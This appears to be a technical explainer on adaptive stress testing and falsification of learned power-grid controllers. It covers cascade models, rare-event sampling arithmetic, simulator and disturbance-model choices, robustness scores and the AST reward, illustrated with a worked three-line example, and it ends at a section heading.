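# Adaptive stress testing and falsification: searching for controller behaviour that triggers cascading failures

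## Cascades, learned controllers and why random testing rarely finds the failures

Adaptive stress testing and falsification run a control system in a simulator to search for conditions that make it fail. Engineers first applied them to aircraft and control software. They matter for power grids because a grid can fail in a *cascade*, where each failure overloads or disables further parts of the system. Researchers now train neural networks to help run grids, and such a network may perform well on every ordinary day but respond to a rare outage in a way that spreads it.

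### How a cascade spreads

A transmission line heats up as it carries power. Above its thermal limit it can sag dangerously close to the ground or damage the equipment around it, so protection devices or operators disconnect it, and engineers say that the line *trips*. The power it carried then divides among the remaining paths. Physics determines that division, and nobody can steer electricity from one power station to one town, as van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai explain in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of learned grid control. If one of those paths is already close to its own limit, the extra flow can push it over. That line then trips too, and its flow shifts to other lines in turn.

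Simulators follow this loop quite literally. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) uses the following procedure on a model of the European grid:

1. Fix how much power enters and leaves the grid at each point, and remove two lines.
2. Recompute the flow on every line that remains.
3. Remove every line whose flow now exceeds its limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no overload remains or the grid splits.

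The procedure starts with the loss of two lines because the model grid is built to survive the loss of any single line. Real operators plan to the same standard, called N−1. An *N−k contingency* is the loss of k of a network's N components. After the grid splits into islands, each island has too much or too little generation for its own customers, and its frequency starts to change. The study counts an island as fully blacked out if its frequency changes faster than 1 hertz per second.

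Step 3 is a simplification. In *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (2026), an overloaded line fails only with some probability, which depends on its flow. The step also leaves out cascades that don't run through overloaded lines, which is a more serious gap. In a final report published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission system operators, an expert panel blamed the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal on a combination of factors. These included oscillations and gaps in voltage control, and they led to fast voltage rises and successive generator disconnections. A simulator that tracks only line overloads cannot reproduce such an event, so no search inside it will find one.

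Most disturbances stay small, but the exceptions can be enormous. Sloothaak, Borst and Zwart (2018), in *The impact of a network split on cascading failure processes*, start from a deliberately bare model. It has n lines, each with a spare capacity drawn evenly between 0 and 1. A first disturbance adds a load of θ/n to every line, where θ sets its strength, and each failure adds a further 1/n to every survivor. An extra load of 1/n brings down about one line in n, so while most lines still stand each failure causes roughly one more. The cascade hovers between dying out and running away. For large n, the chance that at least k lines fail is about

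(2θ/√(2π)) · √((n−k)/n) · 1/√k.

With n = 10,000 and θ = 1, about 8 disturbances in 100 bring down 100 lines or more, and about 8 in 1,000 bring down at least half the network. Summing the formula over all sizes shows that these 8 in 1,000 account for about half of the lines lost on average. The model has no power-flow physics and no controller, so these figures are not a forecast for any real grid. The heavy tail is more credible than the figures, because Sloothaak and colleagues point to the same behaviour in historical blackout records, and *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* derives a power-law tail even with chance failures in step 3. A tester who ignores the rare cases may therefore miss much of the expected damage.

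### What a learned controller does in the loop

Operators interrupt a cascade by moving power off the stressed lines. They can *redispatch*, telling some power stations to produce more and others less, which costs money because it requires producers to be flexible. They can also disconnect or reconnect lines, or split a substation so that its lines no longer all meet at one point, for almost no cost. Finally, they can cut load by disconnecting some customers to protect the rest. A *learned controller* is a trained control policy, usually a neural network, that makes some of these choices or proposes them to a human operator.

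Most such controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the *agent*) learns by trial and error in a simulator. At each step the agent receives a *state*, here the flows, generation, consumption and how the grid is connected, and responds with an *action*, such as opening a line. The simulator returns the next state and a *reward*, a score for the step based, for instance, on how far the lines stay below their limits. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action, or into a probability for each action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of Σ γ^t · r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For testing, engineers freeze the network's weights so the controller stays the same from run to run.

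Much of the work on grids grew out of Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that the French grid operator RTE started in 2019. Agents act every five simulated minutes. They may switch lines, split substations and, in later editions, adjust generators and storage. They may not cut load, and the run ends as soon as any customer or generator loses its connection. On a grid of 36 substations, agents still had about 65,000 possible actions.

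When the controller opens a line to relieve an overload, that line's flow shifts onto its neighbours, just as it does in an outage. The policy has had many chances to learn which neighbours can take the extra flow in familiar states, but it may have had none in a rare state, and the training objective does little to correct this. If a particular pair of outages comes up once in 100,000 training runs and the policy then loses that run's entire return, repairing the flaw would raise the average return by only about 0.001%, too little to notice against the noise of training. With only a few tens of thousands of training runs, the pair will most likely never come up. The network still outputs an action for that state, but it does so by extrapolating from other states.

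A controller's long record without incidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. According to van der Sar and colleagues, the entries after the first competition all use an activation threshold, so the agent does nothing while every line stays below a set loading. Such a controller could go for weeks without making a decision, and those weeks are almost no evidence of how it would act under stress.

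Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, judged that formal proofs work for small neural networks but generally not for those with millions of weights. Even a proof about the neural network alone would not rule out a blackout, because that depends on the controller and the grid together. The alternative is to treat the controller as a black box, feed it disturbances in a simulator and watch what happens. The controller is then the *system under test*, and a *disturbance* is anything it does not choose, such as an outage, a load change or a measurement error.

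### Three testing tasks

Corso and colleagues divide black-box testing into three tasks. Write x for a sequence of disturbances, f(x) for the simulated run that results, and ψ for the requirement that the run should meet, for example that no customer loses power. The *disturbance model* p(x) is the probability distribution from which disturbances are assumed to come. The tasks are then:

- *Falsification*: find any x for which f(x) violates ψ.
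- *Most-likely failure analysis*: among all the x that violate ψ, find the one with the largest p(x).
- *Failure probability estimation*: compute P_fail, the probability that an x drawn from p violates ψ.

In the first two tasks, an *adversary* (a search agent that chooses disturbances to cause failure) looks for a *failure path*, a sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Adaptive stress testing is a way to do the second task one time step at a time.

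Falsification can find failures that reveal little about the controller. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane at the last moment, a collision no driving system can avoid. Similarly, a grid will black out if enough lines are removed, whatever the controller does. Ranking failures by p(x) places these cases below the ones an operator might actually meet. The ranking depends on the disturbance model, though, which is partly guesswork for combinations of outages that have seldom or never happened.

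The probability of the most likely path is also a poor substitute for P_fail. If a controller has one failure path with probability 1 in a million and fifty others with probability 1 in five million each, the search for the most likely failure should return the first path. Repairing it would look like a success, but the total failure probability would fall only from 11 in a million to 10 in a million. An engineer looking for a defect can work with one path, but a regulator deciding whether to accept the controller needs the total.

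### The arithmetic of random testing

The obvious way to attempt all three tasks is *Monte Carlo sampling*: draw disturbances at random from the disturbance model, run the simulator on each draw and count the failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, the first failure arrives after 1/p runs on average. The estimate of p is the number of failures divided by the number of runs N. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, gives its variance as p(1−p)/N. Dividing by p² gives the relative variance, (1−p)/(Np), and for small p the square root of that is close to

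relative standard error ≈ 1/√(Np).

Np is the expected number of failures, and the accuracy of the estimate depends only on that number. Getting the relative error down to 10 per cent takes about 100 failures, however rare they are.

For a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 the formulas give the following.

| Runs (N) | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
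| 1,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 1,000% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 316% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 100% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | practically zero | 10% |

A tester who plans for the average of 100,000 runs therefore has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no failures. A 95 per cent chance of finding at least one takes about 300,000 runs. The last row agrees with a rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) that estimating a failure probability of 10^−r with an error of 10 per cent takes 10^(r+2) samples.

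When failures are rare, Monte Carlo sampling with a small budget is misleading because it usually estimates the failure probability as exactly zero. *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) repeated the sampling 30 times at each of several budgets, on a structural problem with a failure probability of about 1.5 in 100,000. At the smaller budgets, most of the repetitions contained no failures.

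Whether ten million runs is practical depends on the simulator. One week of grid operation in five-minute steps is 2,016 steps. If each step takes ten milliseconds to compute, a run lasts about 20 seconds, and ten million runs take more than six years on one processor or a little over three weeks on a hundred, which is slow but feasible. For slower models it is impractical. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for models that need hours for a single simulation. Even at one hour each, ten million runs would occupy one processor for over a thousand years. The runs must also be repeated whenever the developers retrain the controller, because counts from the old version may not hold for the new one.

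Random sampling gives an estimate that is right on average, and its error does not depend directly on the number of lines or time steps, so a bigger grid hurts only by making each run slower. A few hundred runs will reveal a controller that fails in 3 per cent of weeks. Van der Sar and colleagues report one agent that survived 96.5 per cent of week-long scenarios on a 14-bus test grid, and random tests are adequate for measuring a figure like that. They become wasteful as the controller gets better, because sampling visits disturbances in proportion to their probability. If the controller fails in 1 case in 100,000, then on average all but one of every 100,000 runs go to cases it handles.

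### Where the search methods came from

Search methods use the outcome of earlier runs to choose the next disturbance. One branch, falsification, came out of testing control software. S-TaLiRo, a tool published in 2011, computed how far each simulated run was from violating a formal requirement and used general-purpose optimisers such as simulated annealing to push that distance below zero. Falsification tools have competed every year since 2017 in ARCH-COMP, a contest for tools that test and verify control systems, and Khandait and colleagues list eight in the 2026 edition. Its test models include a car's automatic transmission, the ground-collision avoidance of an F-16 and two neural-network controllers, but no power grid.

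Adaptive stress testing came from aviation. Lee and colleagues were on the team validating ACAS X, a new system the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to warn pilots of impending collisions. The existing system already performed very well, so near misses were rare in simulation, and plain sampling could take a very large number of runs to find one. They instead used reinforcement learning to choose the disturbances, with a reward for reaching a near collision by a probable route. They tested ACAS X prototypes this way in simulated encounters involving two or three aircraft and reported their findings to the developers. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier falsification tools look for the run that violates the requirement by the widest margin, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure.

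## Setting up the simulation, the disturbances and the definition of failure

Before running any of these searches, the tester chooses a simulator, decides what the search can read and change in it, specifies which disturbances can occur and how often, and defines failure. The search can reach failure in any way this setup allows, so a loosely specified setup often produces a "failure" that no real grid would suffer.

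### Choosing a simulator

*Modeling and Identification of Worst-Case Cascading Failures in Power Systems* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) sorts cascade models into three kinds. Some use only the network's topology and ignore the physics. Others compute the steady power flow on every line after each change. The most detailed also simulate how generators and protection devices behave in the seconds between these steady states. Published tests of learned grid controllers mostly use steady flows, because most of these tests run on Grid2Op, an open-source framework from RTE.

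DCSIMSEP is a simpler steady-flow simulator, which Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, used to estimate blackout risk. It relies on the *DC power flow*, which despite its name is an approximation for alternating-current grids. The approximation holds every voltage at its normal level and ignores losses. The flows then follow from one linear equation for each *bus*, a point where lines, generators and customers connect:

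P_i = Σ_j B_ij · (θ_i − θ_j)

P_i is the power entering the grid at bus i, θ_i is the phase angle of the voltage there, and B_ij measures how easily the line between i and j carries power. Each term of the sum is the flow on one line. Removing a line sets its B_ij to zero, and solving the equations again gives the new flows.

The simplest cascade simulators remove every overloaded line at once. DCSIMSEP instead gives each overloaded line a timer that runs out sooner for larger overloads. The timing matters because the first trip can push a second line over its limit or reduce its load. When the grid splits into islands, DCSIMSEP balances each one by quickly changing generator output, tripping generators and shedding load. Simulating one cascade on a 2,383-bus model of the Polish grid took 0.3 to 0.5 seconds on a laptop.

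Rezaei and colleagues note that DCSIMSEP leaves out voltage collapse, in which voltages sink until the grid can no longer deliver the power that customers draw, and dynamic instability, in which generators fall out of step with each other. They note that it also leaves out hidden failures in protection devices, such as a faulty relay that disconnects a healthy line just as its neighbour trips. A controller that reliably provoked any of these could still pass a test in DCSIMSEP. Rezaei and colleagues also ran the simulator without a learned controller, so a tester would have to add the moments at which the controller acts.

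RTE built Grid2Op around the controller and the five-minute steps of its competitions. Grid2Op contains no grid equations. A separate solver, the *backend*, computes the flows, and users can swap it for another. The default is the full alternating-current (AC) calculation, which includes voltages, but Grid2Op's *Parameters* also lists a faster, less precise DC mode. According to *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), the framework also limits how fast generators can change their output and imposes a waiting time before anyone can switch the same line again.

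| | DCSIMSEP | Grid2Op, default settings |
|---|---|---|
| Flows | DC | AC |
| Time | Seconds within one cascade | Steps, usually of five minutes |
| When a line trips | Above 110% of its normal limit; at 150% it takes 5 seconds | After two steps over its limit, or at once above a higher threshold |
| When the grid splits | Generators adjust or trip and load is lost until each island balances | The run ends once a customer or generator loses its connection |
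| Result | Number of lines lost and megawatts shed | State of the grid at every step, and how long the run lasted |

Grid2Op's AC mode can reveal some voltage problems that DCSIMSEP can't. But it still solves for a steady state at each step, so it can't reproduce oscillations like those in the Iberian blackout, and its five-minute steps are much longer than a cascade that unfolds in seconds.

The version of the simulator also affects the results. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Grid2Op* (2026), version 1.11.0 fixed several faults in the cascade and protection code. One fault could start a cascade at the first observation, before the controller had done anything. Such a fault may have caused a failure found in an older version, so testers should record the version and rerun every failure after an upgrade. With a controller that does nothing, version 1.11.0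 ran 250 steps a second on a 118-bus grid and version 1.12.1 ran 1,220. This cuts the time to simulate a week from about eight seconds to under two, allowing nearly five times as many runs in the same computing time.

### What the search can read and change

A search needs much less computation if it can save the simulator's complete state mid-run and return to it. Suppose trouble starts around step 1,900 of a 2,016-step week, and the tester wants to try 100 different outages from that point. This takes about 13,500 simulation steps with a saved state, compared with about 200,000 if every attempt repeats the week from the beginning.

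Grid2Op offers part of this, since its *opponent*, the component that disconnects lines during a run, has functions that return and restore its internal state. The opponent may also use information that the controller lacks, such as the grid's condition one step ahead. This makes failure paths easier to find without distorting their probability, which still comes from the disturbance model. The solver's settings and some physical parameters are harder to access because, according to Grid2Op's documentation, they are inside the backend.

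Many falsification tools need little access to the simulator, and several that Khandait and colleagues compare treat the whole model as a black box. This approach suits commercial software, but every run must restart from the beginning with the same random seed.

Testers may have even less access to a *co-simulation*, which joins separately built models that exchange inputs and outputs at agreed times. Researchers have run adaptive stress testing on a maritime co-simulation. A manufacturer may supply its controller as a sealed module that outsiders cannot open. If the tester can neither save the module's state nor fix its random seed, the same disturbances may produce a different run the second time, so a single failure is weak evidence until it recurs.

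A tester may have access to the grid model without having access to the controller. *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) compares an adversary that can read the controller's network weights with one that can only interact with the grid simulator. Without the weights, the adversary's designers train a copy of the controller, develop disturbances against the copy, then try them on the original. A developer testing its own product doesn't need the copy, but an outside evaluator might. Failures found this way are real if they recur on the original controller. An absence of failures is harder to interpret, because the copy may not share the original's flaws.

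Whatever access the tester has, they should store each failure path at full numerical precision. Khandait and colleagues describe a car benchmark in which the throttle had to stay below 61.2 degrees. One tool found inputs just under that value, but exporting them to a file rounded them to exactly 61.2, and the contest's checking program rejected them as invalid.

### Which disturbances, and how likely

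A disturbance model for outages usually begins with failure statistics. In the test grids that Rezaei and colleagues used, a line fails about once a year and stays out for an hour on average. A year has 8,760 hours, so the probability that line i is out at a random moment is

p_i = λ_i / 8760,

where λ_i is its number of outages per year. For one outage a year this is about 1 in 9,000. If outages are independent, the probabilities multiply, and two particular lines are out together with a probability of about 1.3 in 100 million. The Polish grid has 2,896 lines and transformers. At that rate, two or more of them are out about 4 per cent of the time, though usually not a pair that matters. These figures are partly invented. Rezaei and colleagues had no failure rates for the Polish grid, so they assigned rates at random with the same average and spread as those of a smaller test grid.

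Independence is a stronger assumption than the rates. A storm, a fire or an earthquake can take out neighbouring lines within minutes of each other. Clarfeld, Hines and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages*, model this with a *copula*, a way of tying random events together without changing how often each one happens alone. The construction has four steps:

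1. Give each line a hidden random number from a normal distribution with mean 1. The line goes out when its number falls below zero.
2. Set the spread of that distribution so that the number falls below zero with probability p_i.
3. Correlate the hidden numbers of lines i and j by c_ij = c_0 · e^(−d_ij/L), where d_ij is the distance between the lines, c_0 is the correlation at distance zero and L sets how quickly it fades.
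4. Compute the probability that all the numbers in a chosen set of lines fall below zero together.

Even a weak correlation changes the result a lot, because a joint outage is far out in the tail. If two lines each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of being out, a correlation of 0.15 makes a joint outage roughly eight times as likely as it would be if the outages were independent.

Clarfeld and colleagues applied this to the Polish grid with c_0 between 0.05 and 0.15 and L between 100 and 300 kilometres. The risk from double and triple outages, measured as average load lost, was 1.5 to 5.8 times its value under independence. On a synthetic 10,000-bus grid covering the western United States, it was about 1.3 to 4.5 times as high. Triple outages' share of the risk on the Polish grid rose from under 1 per cent under independence to around 9 per cent. A search limited to pairs of lines therefore misses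 noticeably more of the risk when outages are not independent.

The values of the multipliers are unreliable. No public data give the true positions of the Polish lines, so Clarfeld and colleagues derived positions from a drawing of the network and scaled it to the size of the country. They also chose the correlations rather than fitting them to outage records. The direction of the effect is still hard to doubt, and it matters for any search that ranks failure paths by probability, because assuming independence makes two lines at opposite ends of a country as likely to fail together as two lines on the same ridge.

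Grid2Op's opponent is another ready-made source of outages, but it was designed for a rather different purpose, a 2020 competition. Omnes, Marot and Donnot (2020) describe it in *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems*. At most once in 24 hours, at a random time, it disconnects one of ten listed lines for four hours. Each line's chance of being chosen is proportional to its current loading divided by its average loading, so a line at 90 per cent of its limit that usually runs at 45 per cent is twice as likely to be disconnected as a line at its usual level. This rule favours dangerous outages while spreading them fairly evenly over the ten lines.

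*Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) sets out three aims for the opponent in the following year's competition. It should not be too aggressive, contestants should not be able to predict it, and it should treat them all alike. None of these aims requires realistic outage rates. The opponent causes one outage a day across ten lines, so each line fails about 36 times a year, compared with roughly once a year in Rezaei and colleagues' data. The opponent is useful for training and comparing controllers, but if a tester used it as the disturbance model in adaptive stress testing, the "most likely" failure would be the most likely under the competition's outage rates rather than real ones.

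The disturbance model should also include consumption and generation, which Grid2Op reads from stored time series. In *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control*, de Mol, Viebahn and colleagues (2025) had twenty such scenarios for a 5-bus grid and 1,004 for a 14-bus grid. Unless the tester also allows changes to the series, a search over demand on the 5-bus grid can only choose among the twenty week-long scenarios.

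Causing a failure is trivial if nothing limits the disturbances. Grid2Op's *Opponent Modeling* gives the example of an opponent that disconnects every line feeding one customer. Grid2Op therefore gives its opponent a slowly refilling budget and enforces a minimum gap between outages. The adversary in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* may act only once in every k steps. By contrast, *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses an opponent that may attack at every step and targets heavily loaded lines, to imitate a worsening natural disaster. That may be a reasonable way to train a more robust controller, but a blackout under such conditions is weak evidence of a defect.

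Testers can also penalise disturbances instead of capping them. Zhai and colleagues treated the disturbance as an input to optimise and added a penalty on its squared size, small enough that the damage to the grid dominated. However, a penalty on size treats a rare outage the same as a common one that changes the line by the same amount. Adaptive stress testing penalises improbability instead, so it needs a defensible model of how probable each disturbance is.

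### What counts as failure

Rezaei and colleagues counted a blackout as large when customers lost at least 5 per cent of the total load, and separately examined losses of 40 per cent or more. On the Polish model, which has 24.6 gigawatts of load, those thresholds are about 1.2 and 9.8 gigawatts. On the smaller RTS-96 test grid, none of the double or triple outages they found caused a loss of as much as 20 per cent. Even a good search there for a 40 per cent blackout would have found nothing, and someone who read only that result might have credited the grid or the controller.

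Grid2Op's default is far stricter than either threshold. The first lost connection means "game over", so a village losing power counts the same as a national blackout. Since version 1.11.0, users can turn on an option that lets the run continue after the controller disconnects a customer or generator, so they can measure how much load it disconnected.

The definition of failure also depends on the length of the run. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) stops each run after 200 steps, which is under 17 hours at five minutes a step, whereas de Mol and colleagues used four-week scenarios of 8,064 steps on the 14-bus grid. If a failure has the same small chance at every step, it is about 40 times as likely to occur in the longer run. Some failures also take time to develop. Grid2Op's documentation describes a storage unit that can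 relieve an overload at any single step but runs empty before the lost line returns, so the grid fails during the outage even though it looks secure at each step.

### Turning the requirement into a score

Falsification tools need the requirement in a form that a program can check, and many use *signal temporal logic*, whose formulas state conditions on recorded signals within time bounds. Its two main operators are □[a,b], meaning "at every moment between a and b from now", and ◇[a,b], meaning "at some moment between a and b from now". One benchmark in Khandait and colleagues' contest requires an F-16 to stay above the ground for 15 seconds, written □[0,15] (altitude > 0). A grid requirement could be □[0,60] (share of load served > 0.95), with time in minutes.

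The *robustness score* turns the yes-or-no answer into a number, positive when the run meets the requirement and negative when it violates it. It follows a few rules:

- For "x < c" the score is c − x, and for "x > c" it is x − c.
- "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.
- □ takes the smallest score in its time window, and ◇ takes the largest.

Suppose a line must never stay over its limit for a full ten minutes. If r is the line's loading as a fraction of its limit, this requirement is □[0,20] ◇[0,10] (r < 1), which means that the loading drops below the limit at least once in every ten-minute window that starts in the first 20 minutes. A half-hour run sampled every five minutes might look like this.

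| Minute | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading r | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Margin 1 − r | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.08 | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Largest margin in the next 10 minutes | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.12 | | |

The bottom row applies ◇, and □ then takes the smallest entry in that row, 0.03, so the run narrowly passes. If the loading at minute 20 had been 1.02 instead of 0.97, the margins in the window starting at minute 10 would have been −0.08, −0.04 and −0.02. The largest of these, −0.02, would have been the score for the whole run, and the run would have violated the requirement.

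The calculation uses only the sampled moments. In Khandait and colleagues' contest, the checking program could not confirm some violations reported by a tool that ignored signal values between samples. With five-minute grid data, a brief drop below the limit at minute 12 would interrupt the overload but would not appear in the data.

### When the score misleads

The simplest problem with a score based on lost load is that it stays constant until something trips. If no line opens, the loss is zero whether the busiest line is at 50 per cent of its limit or at 99. Trying a slightly heavier load gives the same score, so the score does not guide the search in that direction. Over such a flat region, even a good optimiser does little better than random sampling.

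Line margins seem the natural replacement because they change before the first trip, but a disconnected line carries no current and therefore has the largest possible margin. As a teaching notebook from Grid2Op (2020) points out, a controller rewarded only for line margins could score very well by disconnecting everything. Grid2Op's game-over conditions exist partly to rule this out. A tester faces the opposite problem, because a grid in total blackout has no overloaded lines and will look like the safest outcome if the score covers only the end of the run.

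Omnes and colleagues used a more informative measure. At each step they simulated the loss of each line on a list, scored each loss 1 if it caused no overload and 0 if it did, and took a weighted sum with 95 per cent of the weight on the worst fifth of the losses. The sum can fall while every line is still in service, because the grid has become less able to survive the next outage. The measure requires one extra simulation per listed line at every step. Because they take it before the controller can react, it measures only how well the controller has prepared.

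Combining several conditions into one score is a problem when their units differ. Suppose every line must stay below 100 megawatts and every voltage must stay within 0.10 of normal, as a fraction of its normal value. In one run, the busiest line reaches 80 megawatts and the worst voltage is off by 0.08. The margins are 20 and 0.02, and "and" takes the smaller, so the score is 0.02. In a second run, the line reaches 99 megawatts and the voltage is unchanged. The score is still 0.02, so the voltage margin masks an overload that is now one megawatt away. Dividing each margin by its limit gives scores of 0.20 for the first run and 0.01 for the second, which is a much better guide. Khandait and colleagues describe the same masking between engine revolutions and road speed. ForeSee, one of the contest's tools, avoids comparing the margins by picking one part of the formula at a time and trying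 to violate it.

Finally, a recorded failure may come from the solver rather than the grid. The AC equations must be solved iteratively from a starting guess, and the solver sometimes fails to converge, either because no workable operating state exists or because the starting guess was poor. Grid2Op ends the run as a game over in both cases, so an adversary rewarded for game overs can earn that reward by finding weak spots in the solver. Testers should recompute such cases from other starting guesses or with another backend, and count any that remain unexplained separately from blackouts. DCSIMSEP largely avoids the problem because its equations are linear, but for the same reason it can return plausible flows for a state that no real grid could hold.

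Even genuine failures can differ in kind. Lehna (2024), in *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, collected about 40,000 data points from failed Grid2Op runs of three controllers and found that they formed five distinct clusters. A tester who records only "failed" loses these differences, along with the flows and trips that would help trace the cause.

### The three-line example

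A system small enough to work out by hand makes these choices concrete. Three identical lines, each with a limit of 100 megawatts, share a load of 240 megawatts, so each carries 80. The simulator is a few lines of arithmetic, and a run lasts ten steps:

1. At each step, one line opens with probability 0.001. The other two then carry 120 megawatts each.
2. The controller reads that flow with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 8 megawatts.
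3. If the reading is above 100 megawatts, the controller cuts 60 megawatts of load. The two lines then carry 90 each and stay in service.
4. If the reading is 100 megawatts or less, the controller does nothing. The two remaining lines trip, and all 240 megawatts are lost.
5. After a handled step, the open line returns and the customers get their power back.

The controller stands in for a trained one: its rule is sensible, and it fails only when a rare outage meets a rare measurement error. Failure means that the remaining lines trip. The true flow is 120 megawatts, so this takes an error of −20 megawatts or lower, which is 2.5 standard deviations below zero. A normal variable falls that low with probability 0.0062. The chance of failure in one step is therefore

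0.001 × 0.0062 = 6.2 in a million,

and over ten steps it is about 6.2 in 100,000. Random sampling needs about 16,000 runs on average to find one failure, and about 48,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

Rezaei and colleagues' 5 per cent threshold would be the wrong definition of failure here. A correct response cuts 60 of 240 megawatts, a loss of 25 per cent, so the threshold would count every line opening as a failure. The failure probability over ten steps would rise to about 1 per cent, and in nearly all of those failures the controller would have responded correctly. The 40 per cent threshold separates correct responses from failures.

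It doesn't help the search much, though. The table compares two scores for a step in which a line has opened. The first is 0.40 minus the fraction of load lost, and the second is the controller's reading minus 100 megawatts.

| Measurement error (MW) | Reading (MW) | Load lost | Score from load lost | Score from the reading (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 25% | 0.15 | 20 |
| −8 | 112 | 25% | 0.15 | 12 |
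| −16 | 104 | 25% | 0.15 | 4 |
| −24 | 96 | 100% | −0.60 | −4 |

The load score is flat until the failure has happened. The reading score falls steadily towards zero, so a search that follows it would reach the failure after a few tries. To use it, the tester needs access to the controller's reading, which a sealed module might not expose, and must have guessed that the reading is what matters. The reading score also has no value in a step where no line opens, so the search must still choose to open a line first.

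The failure probability depends heavily on the disturbance model. Suppose the storm that opens the line also disturbs the sensors, doubling the standard deviation of the error to 16 megawatts when the reading matters. An error of −20 megawatts is then 1.25 standard deviations from zero, and the probability of an error that low or lower is about 0.106. With the same controller and the same three lines, the failure probability per step becomes 17 times as large, and random sampling would need fewer than 1,000 runs on average to find a failure.

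## Adaptive stress testing: searching for the most likely path to failure

In the three-line example, a search guided by the controller's reading can find a dangerous measurement error, but only after a line has opened. The reading also doesn't indicate how improbable the outage or the error is. Adaptive stress testing (AST) addresses both problems by letting an adversary choose one disturbance at every time step. It penalizes the adversary more for less probable disturbances and rewards it most for a run that ends in failure.

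### The objective and the reward

Let s_t be the state of the simulator at step t, including the controller, and let p(x_t | s_t) be the probability that the disturbance model assigns to disturbance x_t in that state. Lee and colleagues define the goal as

maximise Π_t p(x_t | s_t), provided that the run ends in failure,

where Π_t means the product over all steps. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given the state, the disturbance at one step is independent of the disturbances before it. A storm that raises outage rates for six hours breaks this assumption unless the tester makes the storm part of the state.

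Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, so the product has to become a sum. Lee and colleagues use this reward:

- log p(x_t | s_t) at every step before the end of the run
- R_E, a bonus of zero or more, if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the *miss distance*, a number chosen by the tester to express how close the run came to failing

Because log(a·b) = log a + log b, the step rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole product. The logarithm rises whenever the number inside it rises, so the path with the largest sum also has the largest product. (Lee and colleagues credit the logarithm's convexity, but this follows from the logarithm always increasing.) The discount factor γ has to be 1, because a smaller value would penalize a disturbance late in the run less than the same disturbance early on.

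The bonus and the miss distance are needed because the most likely run of all is one in which nothing goes wrong. The three-line example shows how large they must be. Suppose that the simulator draws a measurement error at every step, though the error matters only when a line opens, and that every run lasts the full ten steps. For an error of z standard deviations, the logarithm of the normal density is −0.919 − z²/2. The best failure path has one outage, an error of −2.5 standard deviations in that step and zero error in the other nine:

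| Part of the path | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Nine steps without an outage, 9 × log 0.999 | −0.009 |
| One outage, log 0.001 | −6.908 |
| Ten errors at the peak of the density, 10 × (−0.919) | −9.189 |
| Extra cost of the −2.5 error, −2.5²/2 | −3.125 |
| Total | −19.2 |

The quiet run, with no outage and no error, has a log-likelihood of −9.2. The failure run's log-likelihood is 10 units lower, so it earns the higher reward only if the bonus and the quiet run's miss distance add up to more than 10. If they added up to only 5, a search that correctly maximised its reward would return the quiet run.

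The next table uses a bonus of 100. If a line opens, the miss distance is the controller's reading minus 100 megawatts. Otherwise, it is set arbitrarily to 50.

| Run | Log-likelihood | Miss distance | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outage, no error | −9.2 | 50 | −59.2 |
| Outage, no error | −16.1 | 20 | −36.1 |
| Outage, error of −1.5 standard deviations | −17.2 | 8 | −25.2 |
| Outage, error of −2.5 | −19.2 | failure | 80.8 |
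| Outage, error of −3 | −20.6 | failure | 79.4 |

The total now rises at each stage towards failure. Opening a line increases it even before the controller misreads anything, which could not be seen from the reading alone. Past the threshold, the total falls again because a larger error is less likely and does not increase the bonus.

The reward is the same however severe the failure is, so the search settles on the mildest failure that meets the definition. In the three-line example, the best path has a reading of exactly 100 megawatts, and a slightly smaller error would have prevented the failure. If the tester counts any loss above 5 per cent as a blackout, AST will tend to return losses just above 5 per cent, since these are usually the most likely. A tester who wants to find large cascades has to define failure so that only large cascades count.

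The length of the run can also distort the ranking, because the likelihood of a continuous disturbance is a density, and its value depends on the unit of measurement. A step with zero error adds −0.919 to the total if errors are measured in standard deviations, but +1.6 if they are measured in hundreds of megawatts. If the simulator stopped at the moment of failure, early failures would tend to rank higher with the first unit and late ones with the second. Keeping all runs the same length avoids this, as does scoring each error by −z²/2 alone.

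### Tree search over random seeds

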